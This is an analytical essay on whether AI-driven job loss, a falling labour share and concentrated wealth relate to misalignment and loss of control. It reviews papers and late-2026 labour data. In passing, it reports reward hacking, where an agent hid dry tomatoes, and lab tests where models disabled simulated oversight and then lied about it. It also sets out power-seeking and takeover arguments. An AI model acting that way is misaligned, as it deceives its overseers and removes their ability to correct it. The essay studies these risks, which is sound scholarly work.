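# Is economic change from AI a safety problem? How job loss and concentrated wealth relate to misalignment and loss of control

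## The two concerns and the ways they could be connected

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of its work deals with the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody manages to stop it. Another concern is economic, that capable AI may take over much of the work people now do for a living and the income may go to whoever owns the systems. Some people treat this as a safety problem in its own right, or as something that could lead to the same loss of control. Others leave it to labour and tax policy. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because writers use words such as "alignment" and "control" in several incompatible ways.

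### Misalignment and intent alignment

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because the goal that developers specify poorly represents what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats the well-known case of an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Misalignment can also happen because a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

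Intent alignment is the property that such systems lack. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines it narrowly: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. His comparison is a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples for someone who in fact prefers oranges has made a mistake, but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to please. The definition covers motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. It also leaves out whether the operator wants anything good. (Christiano concedes that it is imprecise, partly because nobody has a settled account of what a "motive" is in a machine.)

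A hypothetical example shows how an aligned AI system can still harm workers. A supermarket chain asks the system to plan its staff's shifts at the lowest possible wage cost. The system predicts when customers will come, splits the working day into three-hour shifts and publishes each week's plan two days ahead. The managers understand the plan and like it, and by Christiano's definition the system is aligned with the chain. But the cashiers earn less than before and can no longer arrange childcare. The system has not malfunctioned, and one that followed the managers' wishes even more faithfully might well make things worse for the cashiers.

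Whether the shift planner is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow several answers, depending on context: developers, users, particular communities, or society as a whole. Thorstad quotes another definition, on which goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. On the broader of these readings, a good deal of economic harm is misalignment by definition, so there is no longer a question of how the two concerns relate. If the intentions that count are those of developers or users, the shift planner is aligned but harmful, and how the two concerns relate remains an open question.

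### Power-seeking and loss of control

Misalignment may be trivial, as in Thorstad's example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The worry about catastrophe also depends on the idea that a wide range of goals would give a system reason to acquire power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and gives money as an example. Staying in operation also counts because, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none afterward. A power-seeking AI, then, is a misaligned system that gathers resources and influence because these serve its goals, whatever the goals are.

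Thorstad sets out the best-known argument built on this idea, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this argument, it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI systems that can pursue goals on their own, and there are strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems prove much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people, and the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Money appears in the argument as a reason to build the systems, but wages and ownership play no part in it.

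Thorstad thinks the argument moves between three claims of very different strength: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would be useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that language models seem to understand such competing considerations. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. That is thin evidence about conduct, because a model can give a sensible answer in conversation without giving up any goal. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But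 the ruthlessness in those tests came from the experimenters' instructions. Neither result affects Thorstad's logical point that agents would not necessarily pursue power just because it is useful to them, and someone who expects catastrophe has to argue for the strongest claim.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as access to critical infrastructure. That tendency could come from misalignment or from a person directing the system to undermine control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research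 Priorities* (2026) described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

This definition describes an active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight. Bengio and colleagues also mention a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions of society and gradually lose control. The economic concern relates much more directly to the passive kind, and a broad definition of loss of control has to include it. People may lose the ability to correct, stop or steer AI systems or the institutions that those systems run.

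### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically, especially with malicious intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division missed a great deal because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and competition around it.

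Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. To distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A more careful engineer may prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal may prevent misuse, but changing one agent's behaviour leaves a structural risk about the same.

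Economic change fits this description and neither of the others. Suppose one insurer keeps its claims clerks while its competitors replace theirs with software that works well. Its costs are now higher, it loses customers, and in the end its clerks lose their jobs as well. No system has failed, and no manager has done anything more sinister than cut costs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves list labour displacement among the structural effects, if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour, and monopolistic markets, if AI favours large firms. (A company that used AI to rig a market illegally would be a case of misuse. The boxes sort routes to harm, and the same harm can arrive by more than one.)

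Economic structure, such as competition between companies, can also affect how safe AI systems are. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person. Many commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

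Later schemes kept the third category and rearranged the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, splits the accident category into mistakes, where the system does not know that it will cause harm, and misalignment, where in some sense it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts mass unemployment and the concentration of power under "systemic" risks, which do not require any single system to behave badly. Grey and Segerie also warn that most real cases will mix their categories.

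### Three kinds of economic change

"Economic change from AI" can mean people losing their work to machines, income moving from labour to capital, or ownership concentrating in fewer hands. People often discuss the three together, but each can happen without the others.

The middle one can be measured by the labour share, which is the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital. In an invented country with 100 workers and a yearly income of 1,000, wages come to 600, or 6 per worker, and owners receive 400, so the labour share is 60%. AI then raises the country's income to 1,500. Total wages rise slightly, to 630, while the owners' income more than doubles, to 870. The labour share falls to 630 divided by 1,500, or 42%.

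Workers as a group earn 5% more than before, although their share has dropped by 18 percentage points. The 42% share does not determine either of the other two changes. The 630 may go to all 100 workers at 6.30 each, or to 70 workers at 9 each while the other 30 have no job. The 870 may go to pension funds in which every citizen holds a stake, or to the owners of three companies. These outcomes are very different, so an argument about one may not apply to another.

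The evidence also differs from one change to another. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues, whose sources predate December 2025, cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, and others that found a fall in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. On income, they say only that adoption may shift earnings from labour to capital owners. In its definitions, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, likewise separates the concentration of power and resources among those with access to powerful AI from inequality and worse or automated jobs. It gives the race between AI developers a third definition, which is sensible because a race may speed up all three changes but is not itself one of them.

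### Four possible relations

First, economic change may be *a harm large enough to count in itself*, even if nobody loses control of any AI system. Whether it is depends on how many people suffer, how badly, and whether they recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and they give mass unemployment that destabilises entire economies as an example. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery, so a depression that ends after twenty years would not qualify, however terrible.

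Economic change may instead be *a cause of lost control*. In that case it matters because of what it leads to, and every step from one to the other has to be true. One possible step is competition. Bengio and colleagues observe that firms may face pressure to cut back on costly safeguards, such as limits on what a system may access. The Uber crash is a small, real example, but rivalry between companies caused it. Unemployment and the labour share played no part, so anyone who claims that *job loss* leads to lost control needs different evidence.

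The economic change may also be *a form of lost control* itself, with no causal chain between the two. The main example is gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humanity could lose its influence step by step without any takeover. Whether the change counts as lost control depends on whose control is meant. Bales distinguishes three ways people could lack power: in domination, others hold illegitimate power over them; in incapacitation, they cannot build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter; in disenfranchisement, human beings no longer shape where civilisation goes. Bales is concerned with AI systems as the new holders of power, but the terms are also useful when the holders are human. If a handful of owners ran the whole economy, most people might be dominated and incapacitated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because even the whims of a single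 dictator are human influence.

Finally, economic change may be *a problem whose remedies help or hinder work on misalignment*, and vice versa. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss a tension of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general abilities. They argue that misaligned AGI threatens catastrophe, but that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by the people it serves. Many current alignment techniques, they argue, plausibly increase the risk of misuse. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, because some approaches to alignment would not increase that risk. Remedies can also help with both problems. Bengio and colleagues list pacing the deployment of AI as one measure against labour-market harm, since it gives workers time to adapt, and a slower pace could also give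 safety testers more time. Remedies could interact in these ways even if economic change neither caused a loss of control nor amounted to one.

### What "belongs to AI safety" can mean

Whether economic change belongs to AI safety may depend on what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares two definitions. Under the Safety Conception, the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, including economic harms. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems, so most present-day economic harm would be marginal to it. (Laws that define "catastrophic risk" set other boundaries for their own purposes.) Even under the broader Safety Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on the private concentration of power and resources as safety research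 but exclude much work on power and legitimacy, because its questions are not naturally about reducing harm.

The question may also be who should work on what. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the word "safety" mainly because the boundaries of a field influence which projects researchers take up and which experts politicians consult. They expect the wide meaning to reduce more harm, since a field that adopted it would rank projects by merit instead of automatically favouring catastrophic risks. Whether a real community with limited money would rank projects this way is an empirical question. Researchers can also count something as an AI risk without working on it. Shah and colleagues include structural risks in their list of AI risks but leave them outside the scope of their paper, because such risks often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address.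 Zwetsloot and Dafoe had earlier responded to the same difficulty by calling for social scientists and historians to join the engineers.

A legislator may not care whether unemployment counts as an AI safety problem or who should study it, and may want to know which policies to adopt. A rule that slows deployment, or one that limits how much of the economy a single firm may run on its own systems, has the same effects whatever it is called. Someone could consistently hold that unemployment is not an AI safety problem in the ordinary sense, that labour economists, not alignment researchers, should study it, and that one law should still address both unemployment and AI safety.

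## The proposal to make the future of work a safety priority

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the field should address the kind of harm that the supermarket's shift planner causes. They criticize AI safety researchers for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk when the greatest immediate danger may be what AI does to people's working lives. They want jobs, pay and bargaining power to count as safety matters alongside catastrophic risks.

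### From insecure jobs to lost agency

Their factual premise is that AI companies have moved from building tools that assist workers to building systems that replace them, and that this is happening faster than people can adapt. They cite a study of online job markets in which posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT, and posts for image creation by 17% after image generators appeared. (They also cite a finding that programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. That fits the premise less well, because cheaper programming may lead firms either to hire fewer programmers or to order more software.)

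The proposal uses two old theories of household spending to explain why insecurity hurts. According to the life-cycle hypothesis, people save while they work so that they can live about as well in retirement. According to the permanent income hypothesis, people spend in line with the income they expect over the long run, so one bad month changes little. Both theories assume that people can roughly foresee their earnings. A 35-year-old translator who cannot tell whether her occupation will exist in ten years may put off buying a flat and save the money instead, even if she never loses a day's work. The harm therefore reaches far more people than those who lose their jobs. But this argument is not specific to AI, since a trade war could create the same insecurity for a steelworker.

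Other theories in the paper deal with who gains. Rent-seeking means making money through political or legal manipulation, at society's expense. Hazra and colleagues see it in AI firms' lobbying and in their control over training data. They also borrow a distinction from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson between inclusive institutions, which let most people take part in the economy, and extractive ones, which concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. They count generative AI firms as extractive because the firms train models on the work of writers and artists without paying them fairly, and the models then compete with those people.

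The paper is weakest where it presents job loss as a kind of technical fault. Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the later work that shortcuts create. Hazra and colleagues apply the term to untested, unreliable models, then extend it to the unstable careers that AI brings. But more testing would make the models more reliable and might well speed up job losses. A hospital has little reason to replace staff with a model that invents symptoms, and a much better reason once the model works.

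Nearly all of the paper's argument rests on harms that people suffer now or will suffer soon: insecure incomes, weaker bargaining power, poor countries' dependence on imported AI, students who learn less, and artists without royalties. It covers the loss of human agency only briefly. In the introduction, Hazra and colleagues draw on the literature on gradual disempowerment to suggest that replacing workers could weaken people's influence as voters and consumers, and also the influence they have because institutions need their participation. Later, in reply to readers who would reserve "safety" for catastrophes, they cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risks, such as a takeover, and accumulative ones, which build up through slow erosion. They suggest that declining prosperity and impaired learning could feed polarisation and end in catastrophe, but they do not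 trace the steps. The paper makes a fairly full case that job loss is a harm in itself, but relies mostly on other people's work for the claim that job loss leads to lost control.

Hazra and colleagues recommend that governments modernise unemployment insurance and offer retraining. They want researchers to favour AI with open data and open weights, which would reduce the dominance of the largest companies. They also want lawmakers to require watermarks in AI-generated content, disclosure of training data, and royalties for creators, and workers to lobby so that the industry does not capture its regulators. They consider slowing AI development but decide against it because the work might move elsewhere.

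For the royalties they point to a scheme based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add across every order in which they could all join. Suppose a model earns 60 if trained on only Ann's books, 40 on only Ben's, 80 on both and nothing on neither. Ann adds 60 if she joins first and 40 if she joins second, so she gets 50. Ben adds 40 if he joins first and 20 if he joins second, so he gets 30. This is a neat way to pay authors, but a call-centre clerk who loses her job to the same model gets nothing unless her own work is in the training data.

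The proposal includes open weights as a remedy for concentrated economic power, but they make loss of control harder to prevent, a drawback that Hazra and colleagues do not weigh. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, points out that publishing them ends all ongoing control over the model. A developer that later discovers dangerous behaviour cannot withdraw it.

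The paper also raises the objection that markets will adapt, as they did when the Industrial Revolution displaced artisans and created new industries, but does not answer it. This is a strange omission, because if the objection is right, the proposal is much less urgent.

### Whether a misaligned economy rules out aligned AI

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that AI systems developed by companies in the present economy are unlikely to be aligned with human wellbeing or a stable environment. Their reason is that the economy itself pursues endless growth, which is not aligned with those goals. Although they call alignment under these conditions unlikely rather than impossible, they also write that aligning AI "means first aligning our economic system", which makes economic reform a precondition.

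This argument works only if "alignment" means the same thing in the premise and the conclusion, and it does not. O'Neill and colleagues define the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems behave consistently with human intentions and values and do not produce unintended or harmful outcomes. That definition combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. The shift planner, for example, does what its operator intends but harms the cashiers. An economy has no operator whose intentions it could follow or violate, so calling it misaligned can only mean that its results are bad for people or for the planet.

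The conclusion does not follow on Christiano's narrow definition, under which an aligned system tries to do what its operator wants. A company that cares only about profit has good reason to want such a system. If "aligned" means "good for people and the environment", the conclusion follows easily, but then it amounts to saying that a harmful economy will put its tools to harmful use, whether they are AI systems, lorries or spreadsheets.

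O'Neill and colleagues also offer two causal links that don't rely on a double meaning. One is that developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. This confuses what a company wants with what its product learns. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward answers that people or automatic checks approve of. A company can want to grow without rewarding its model for pursuing growth. The other link, that companies racing for profit neglect safety, is plausible, as the Uber crash suggests. But it would support an agreement between rivals, or strict safety law, at least as well as it would support ending economic growth.

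An economy without a growth goal would not necessarily produce aligned AI. The tomato-watering agent could have put a bucket over its head under any economic system. O'Neill and colleagues propose that AI should "satisfice", which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. Their thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner edge is a minimum for human needs and whose outer edge is a maximum for environmental damage. They think an AI system with that task is less likely to end in disaster than one that maximises GDP. The proposal has some merit, because a goal with an upper limit gives a system less reason to expand indefinitely. But the thresholds have to be measured, and a system could falsify the measurements, just as the agent hid the dry tomatoes. It may also seek a great deal of power to make certain that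 it stays within the limits.

O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs easiest to automate, according to 2013 estimates, tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. With 2023 estimates, that pattern weakens or even reverses. AI may therefore take work that people would miss for more than the pay, which is why they prefer a guaranteed job to a basic income. They also want developers to build tools that people use for specific problems instead of agents that act on their own. This could protect workers and human control, whatever one thinks of growth.

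### The case for a separate agenda

Someone who accepts that AI threatens jobs might still want AI safety researchers to leave the problem to others, because many people already work on it. Governments run unemployment insurance, and unions negotiate over AI, as in the Writers Guild of America contracts that Hazra and colleagues themselves cite. *How Can Economists Have an Impact* advises researchers to ask how many people a risk affects, how badly, and how many others are already trying to reduce it. It notes that much of the economics of AI is labour economics. Extinction is harder to publish on, because economists like to study trade-offs and extinction leaves none to study.

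*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, an online essay, replies that jobs get only a small number of good posts a year on forums such as LessWrong, where much discussion of AI safety takes place. But that measures neglect within one community, and what an extra researcher can achieve depends on how many people work on the problem anywhere. A better reply is that far fewer people study the loss of nearly all paid work, the case someone worried about human control would care about, than study ordinary job displacement. Most economists, as O'Neill and colleagues note, do not expect artificial general intelligence, so they study AI as one more technology that displaces some jobs and creates others.

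The next argument is that unemployment, unlike extinction, can end. The essay responds by comparing expected deaths, saying that a 50% chance of 50 million deaths deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5% chance of 5 billion. Both come to 25 million expected deaths. But five billion deaths would leave some three billion people alive, so the comparison leaves out extinction and the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived later. The 50 million figure is also doubtful. The essay relies on research that links each extra percentage point of unemployment to about 40,000 more deaths a year in the United States. At that rate, a rise of twenty points would mean 800,000 more deaths a year, and the country would take more than sixty years to reach 50 million. The figure only makes sense if mass unemployment lasts for decades across the rich world and governments fail to respond.

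The essay's point about timing is more persuasive. If a dangerous AI system appears during a depression, the government that has to deal with it may be poor, distrusted and busy with unrest. Unemployment would then make another disaster worse, even if the unemployment itself could be reversed. *How Can Economists Have an Impact* describes a longer chain of effects, in which growth changes inequality, inequality changes how people vote, votes change how leaders regulate AI, and regulation changes the race between firms. It is unclear whether this would speed up the race or slow it down. Voters who have lost their jobs to AI might well demand stricter rules, which would slow it down.

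(What a country can reverse, a worker often cannot. Research by the bank Goldman Sachs on past automation, as IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports, found that people whom machines displaced often lost more earnings than others who lost their jobs.)

The methods differ too. Someone who studies the inside of neural networks has no special skill at designing unemployment insurance. The technical measures that Hazra and colleagues recommend, such as watermarks and detectors, suit machine-learning researchers, but they protect authorship and do very little for a clerk who loses a job to AI. Economists can help with misalignment, but through a different branch of economics from the one that studies wages. In contract theory, for example, Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who does not know everything an agent could do should pay the agent a fixed share of the results.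 The proof assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the employer. That assumption fails for powerful AI agents, and the UK AI Security Institute lists finding a replacement as an open problem.

Finally, a wider meaning of "safety" may weaken the word. If a company spent its safety budget on retraining schemes and truthfully reported that the budget had doubled, neither a regulator nor a customer could tell from this whether anyone had checked its models for dangerous behaviour. Hazra and colleagues' paper stretches the word far enough to cover college essays, machine-written peer reviews and copyright law as well as job loss. This risk is a reason to budget for and report economic work separately from work on dangerous model behaviour, but it does not show that one organisation should never do both.

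### How wages could rise and then collapse

The argument from reversibility depends more than the others on what kind of unemployment AI causes. A recession ends when demand recovers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a different case, in which wages may rise for years while machines take over one task after another, and then collapse when machines take over the last one.

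In the model, producing anything requires many tasks, from simple to complex, and machines become able to do the simple ones first. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without the rest. As machines make the automated tasks cheap, output comes to depend on the tasks that only people can do, and human work becomes scarce and valuable. For example, a hypothetical product sells for 200 and requires ten one-hour tasks. Machines can do each automated task for 2, and the workers receive the rest of the sale price.

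| Tasks automated | Cost of machines | Hours of human work | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 38 |
| 9 | 18 | 1 | 182 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | at most 2 |

With nine tasks automated, a worker earns nine times the starting wage. Once a machine can do the tenth task, nobody will pay a person more than 2 to do it.

The example is optimistic about the period before full automation. It assumes that customers will buy ten times as many products at the old price, so that everyone still has work, and that machines are plentiful. Korinek and Suh give conditions under which wages would collapse, without predicting that they will. They describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation runs ahead, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and wages fall well before all tasks are automated. If there are always enough complex tasks that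 only people can do, wages may rise forever.

If those conditions hold, good wages today are no evidence against a collapse later, which makes the theory hard to test in advance. Wages would also not recover as they do after a recession, because machines would still be able to do the work. Governments could still tax the owners and distribute the income, so the damage would be permanent only if people had lost the power to make governments do this.

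### Jobs, productivity and income in late 2026

Most occupations are still far from having AI do every task. *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (Richter, 2026) cites a Google study of how people use the company's AI products. Workers use them in 68% of occupations, but the median occupation with any use has it in only 21% of tasks. Just 3% of occupations use AI for more than three quarters of their tasks. People also use other companies' AI, so the true figures are probably higher. According to Census Bureau figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), 25% of US businesses use AI. The bureau widened its survey question in November 2025, so older figures are not a fair comparison.

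Employment as a whole has not collapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected 90,000 new ones. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4% as 178,000 people left the labour force. Tighter immigration policy and retirements mean that the country needs fewer new jobs than it used to, by some estimates almost none, so weak job growth is not in itself a sign of automation. The year's average of 70,000 new jobs a month was well above the 9,700 of 2025 and well below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. (*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* is wrong that official unemployment covers only people on benefits. The rate does miss those who have stopped looking, however, so the essay is right to watch participation as well.)

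Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI are a poor guide to its effect on employment. IBTimes UK reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 such layoffs announced in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 13,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so those blamed on AI are less than 1% of the total. The monthly count jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, which probably reflects how companies explain their decisions more than what AI can do. The counts also leave out jobs that companies leave unfilled. A Goldman Sachs model meant to capture the net effect put the loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs оценил превышение тренда занятости в дата-центрах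 в 319 тыс* (2026).

The clearest signs of harm are among people starting their careers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast the loss of about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI could do much of the work, while employment among experienced workers held steady. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so staff cuts across a whole company would not produce this result. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

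The same researchers updated the study in August 2026. Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień. Wystarczy, że nie będzie pracy* (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 original jobs, the more exposed occupations therefore had 89 left, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown like the less exposed ones. According to Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), slower hiring explains most of the gap, and the researchers do not claim that AI alone caused it. Germany shows a similar pattern. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute found a 14% fall since 2022 in full-time jobs for people aged 20 to 24 in highly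 exposed occupations, although total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%.

Other researchers looked for an effect on young people and did not find one. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. It found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates, even when it counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The EU agency Eurofound, whose findings Infobae also covers, found that the hiring rate for young Europeans fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For people aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger proportional drop.

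These findings conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who cannot find a programming job and goes to work in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would detect this change, but Fairlie and Wu would not. If this is what is happening, the present harm is limited to worse first jobs for some young people, and perhaps worse careers later on. That would give Hazra and colleagues some support, though the harm so far would be much smaller than the disruption of human agency they describe.

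If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but no faster than the 2.2% average since late 2019. AI cannot have started this improvement, because it began three years before ChatGPT was released.

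Labour's share of income looks most alarming. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The Tribune gives 53.0% for the same quarter, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026) gives 71.3% of corporate income for the first quarter. These figures measure pay against different totals, so each is useful for following its own trend but can't be meaningfully compared with the others.

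The figure fell to 49.6% from a peak of about 58%, in a decline that began in the 1970s. Economists blame earlier technology, globalisation, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very large, productive firms. Part of the fall comes from how income is classified, because many highly paid partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their income in a form that the statistics count as profit.

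AI has probably contributed to the steep fall in labour's share of national income over the past few years, though not mainly by taking jobs. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic, and technology companies earned an outsize part of them, largely because of spending on AI data centres. These companies need few workers. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. When a data centre buys chips from Nvidia, the profit lowers labour's share even if no worker has lost a job. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that AI could also be lowering the share by taking over tasks from highly paid people, who then settle for jobs that pay less. Nobody has yet worked out how much each effect contributes. The difference matters because competition could reduce Nvidia's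 profits but would not restore the displaced workers' old salaries.

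## The argument that AI income removes the reason to invest in people

If machines did nearly all paid work, governments could still tax the machines' owners and share out the money. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments would lose their reasons to do so. The title refers to the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because the state's income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect, in far more countries and probably more strongly.

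### Why states and companies look after people

The argument starts from the premise that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, or can remove their leaders, by voting or revolting. A state that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies that need skilled staff behave similarly. A Silicon Valley firm's free laundry service, for example, may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

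Suppose a state spends 100,000 on a child's education, and she later pays 150,000 more in tax than she would have paid without it. The state comes out 50,000 ahead, so it has a financial reason to educate her even if it doesn't care about her welfare. If AI can do almost every job better and more cheaply than she can, her education still costs 100,000 but brings in almost no extra tax. Drago and Laine use this point against people who think jobs such as teaching are safe because parents will always want a human teacher. Parents may well want one, but the state has less reason to fund the school, and parents without wages cannot fund it themselves.

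The state would tax AI companies and their corporate customers instead. Those companies would go on trading land, energy, chips and robots with one another, with governments and with very rich individuals, so much of the economy might not need ordinary people even as customers. Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of government revenue for early signs of this. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies come to supply similar shares in other countries, the curse is taking hold. Anyone can check this in published accounts, which makes it a better test than most in this debate. But it measures only a government's incentive to neglect its people, and Norway has mostly avoided doing so despite its oil revenue.

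People would also lose bargaining power, because they could no longer strike or take their skills to a competitor. Talented newcomers could no longer overtake the rich. Today, the rich often struggle to hire talent because gifted people are rare, hard to recognise and often devoted to their own projects. If AI matched those people, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a thousand copies of it. Whoever owned capital at that point would keep the advantage, perhaps permanently.

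Most people would still end up poor and powerless if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, so the argument doesn't require misalignment. Better intent alignment would not prevent the curse and could well speed it up, since AI that reliably follows instructions is a better substitute for an employee. Drago and Laine mention extinction as the worst outcome, after a long drift towards whatever increases AI's power, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

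However, governments look after people both because they need their economic contribution and because people vote, and AI directly removes only the first reason. Most pensioners cost the state more than they pay in, but politicians still court them for their votes. Drago and Laine think that votes count partly because leaders need voters to sustain the economy and the army. Much therefore depends on whether elections would still constrain a government that no longer needed its voters as workers or soldiers. The example of pensioners doesn't settle this, because they have always lived among workers and soldiers whom the state did need.

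According to this argument, competition pushes even well-meaning governments to stop investing in their people. States compete to survive, and new technology changes which kinds of state do. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread out again. In the same way, a country that spends its AI tax revenue on a basic income may fall behind a rival that spends it on data centres.

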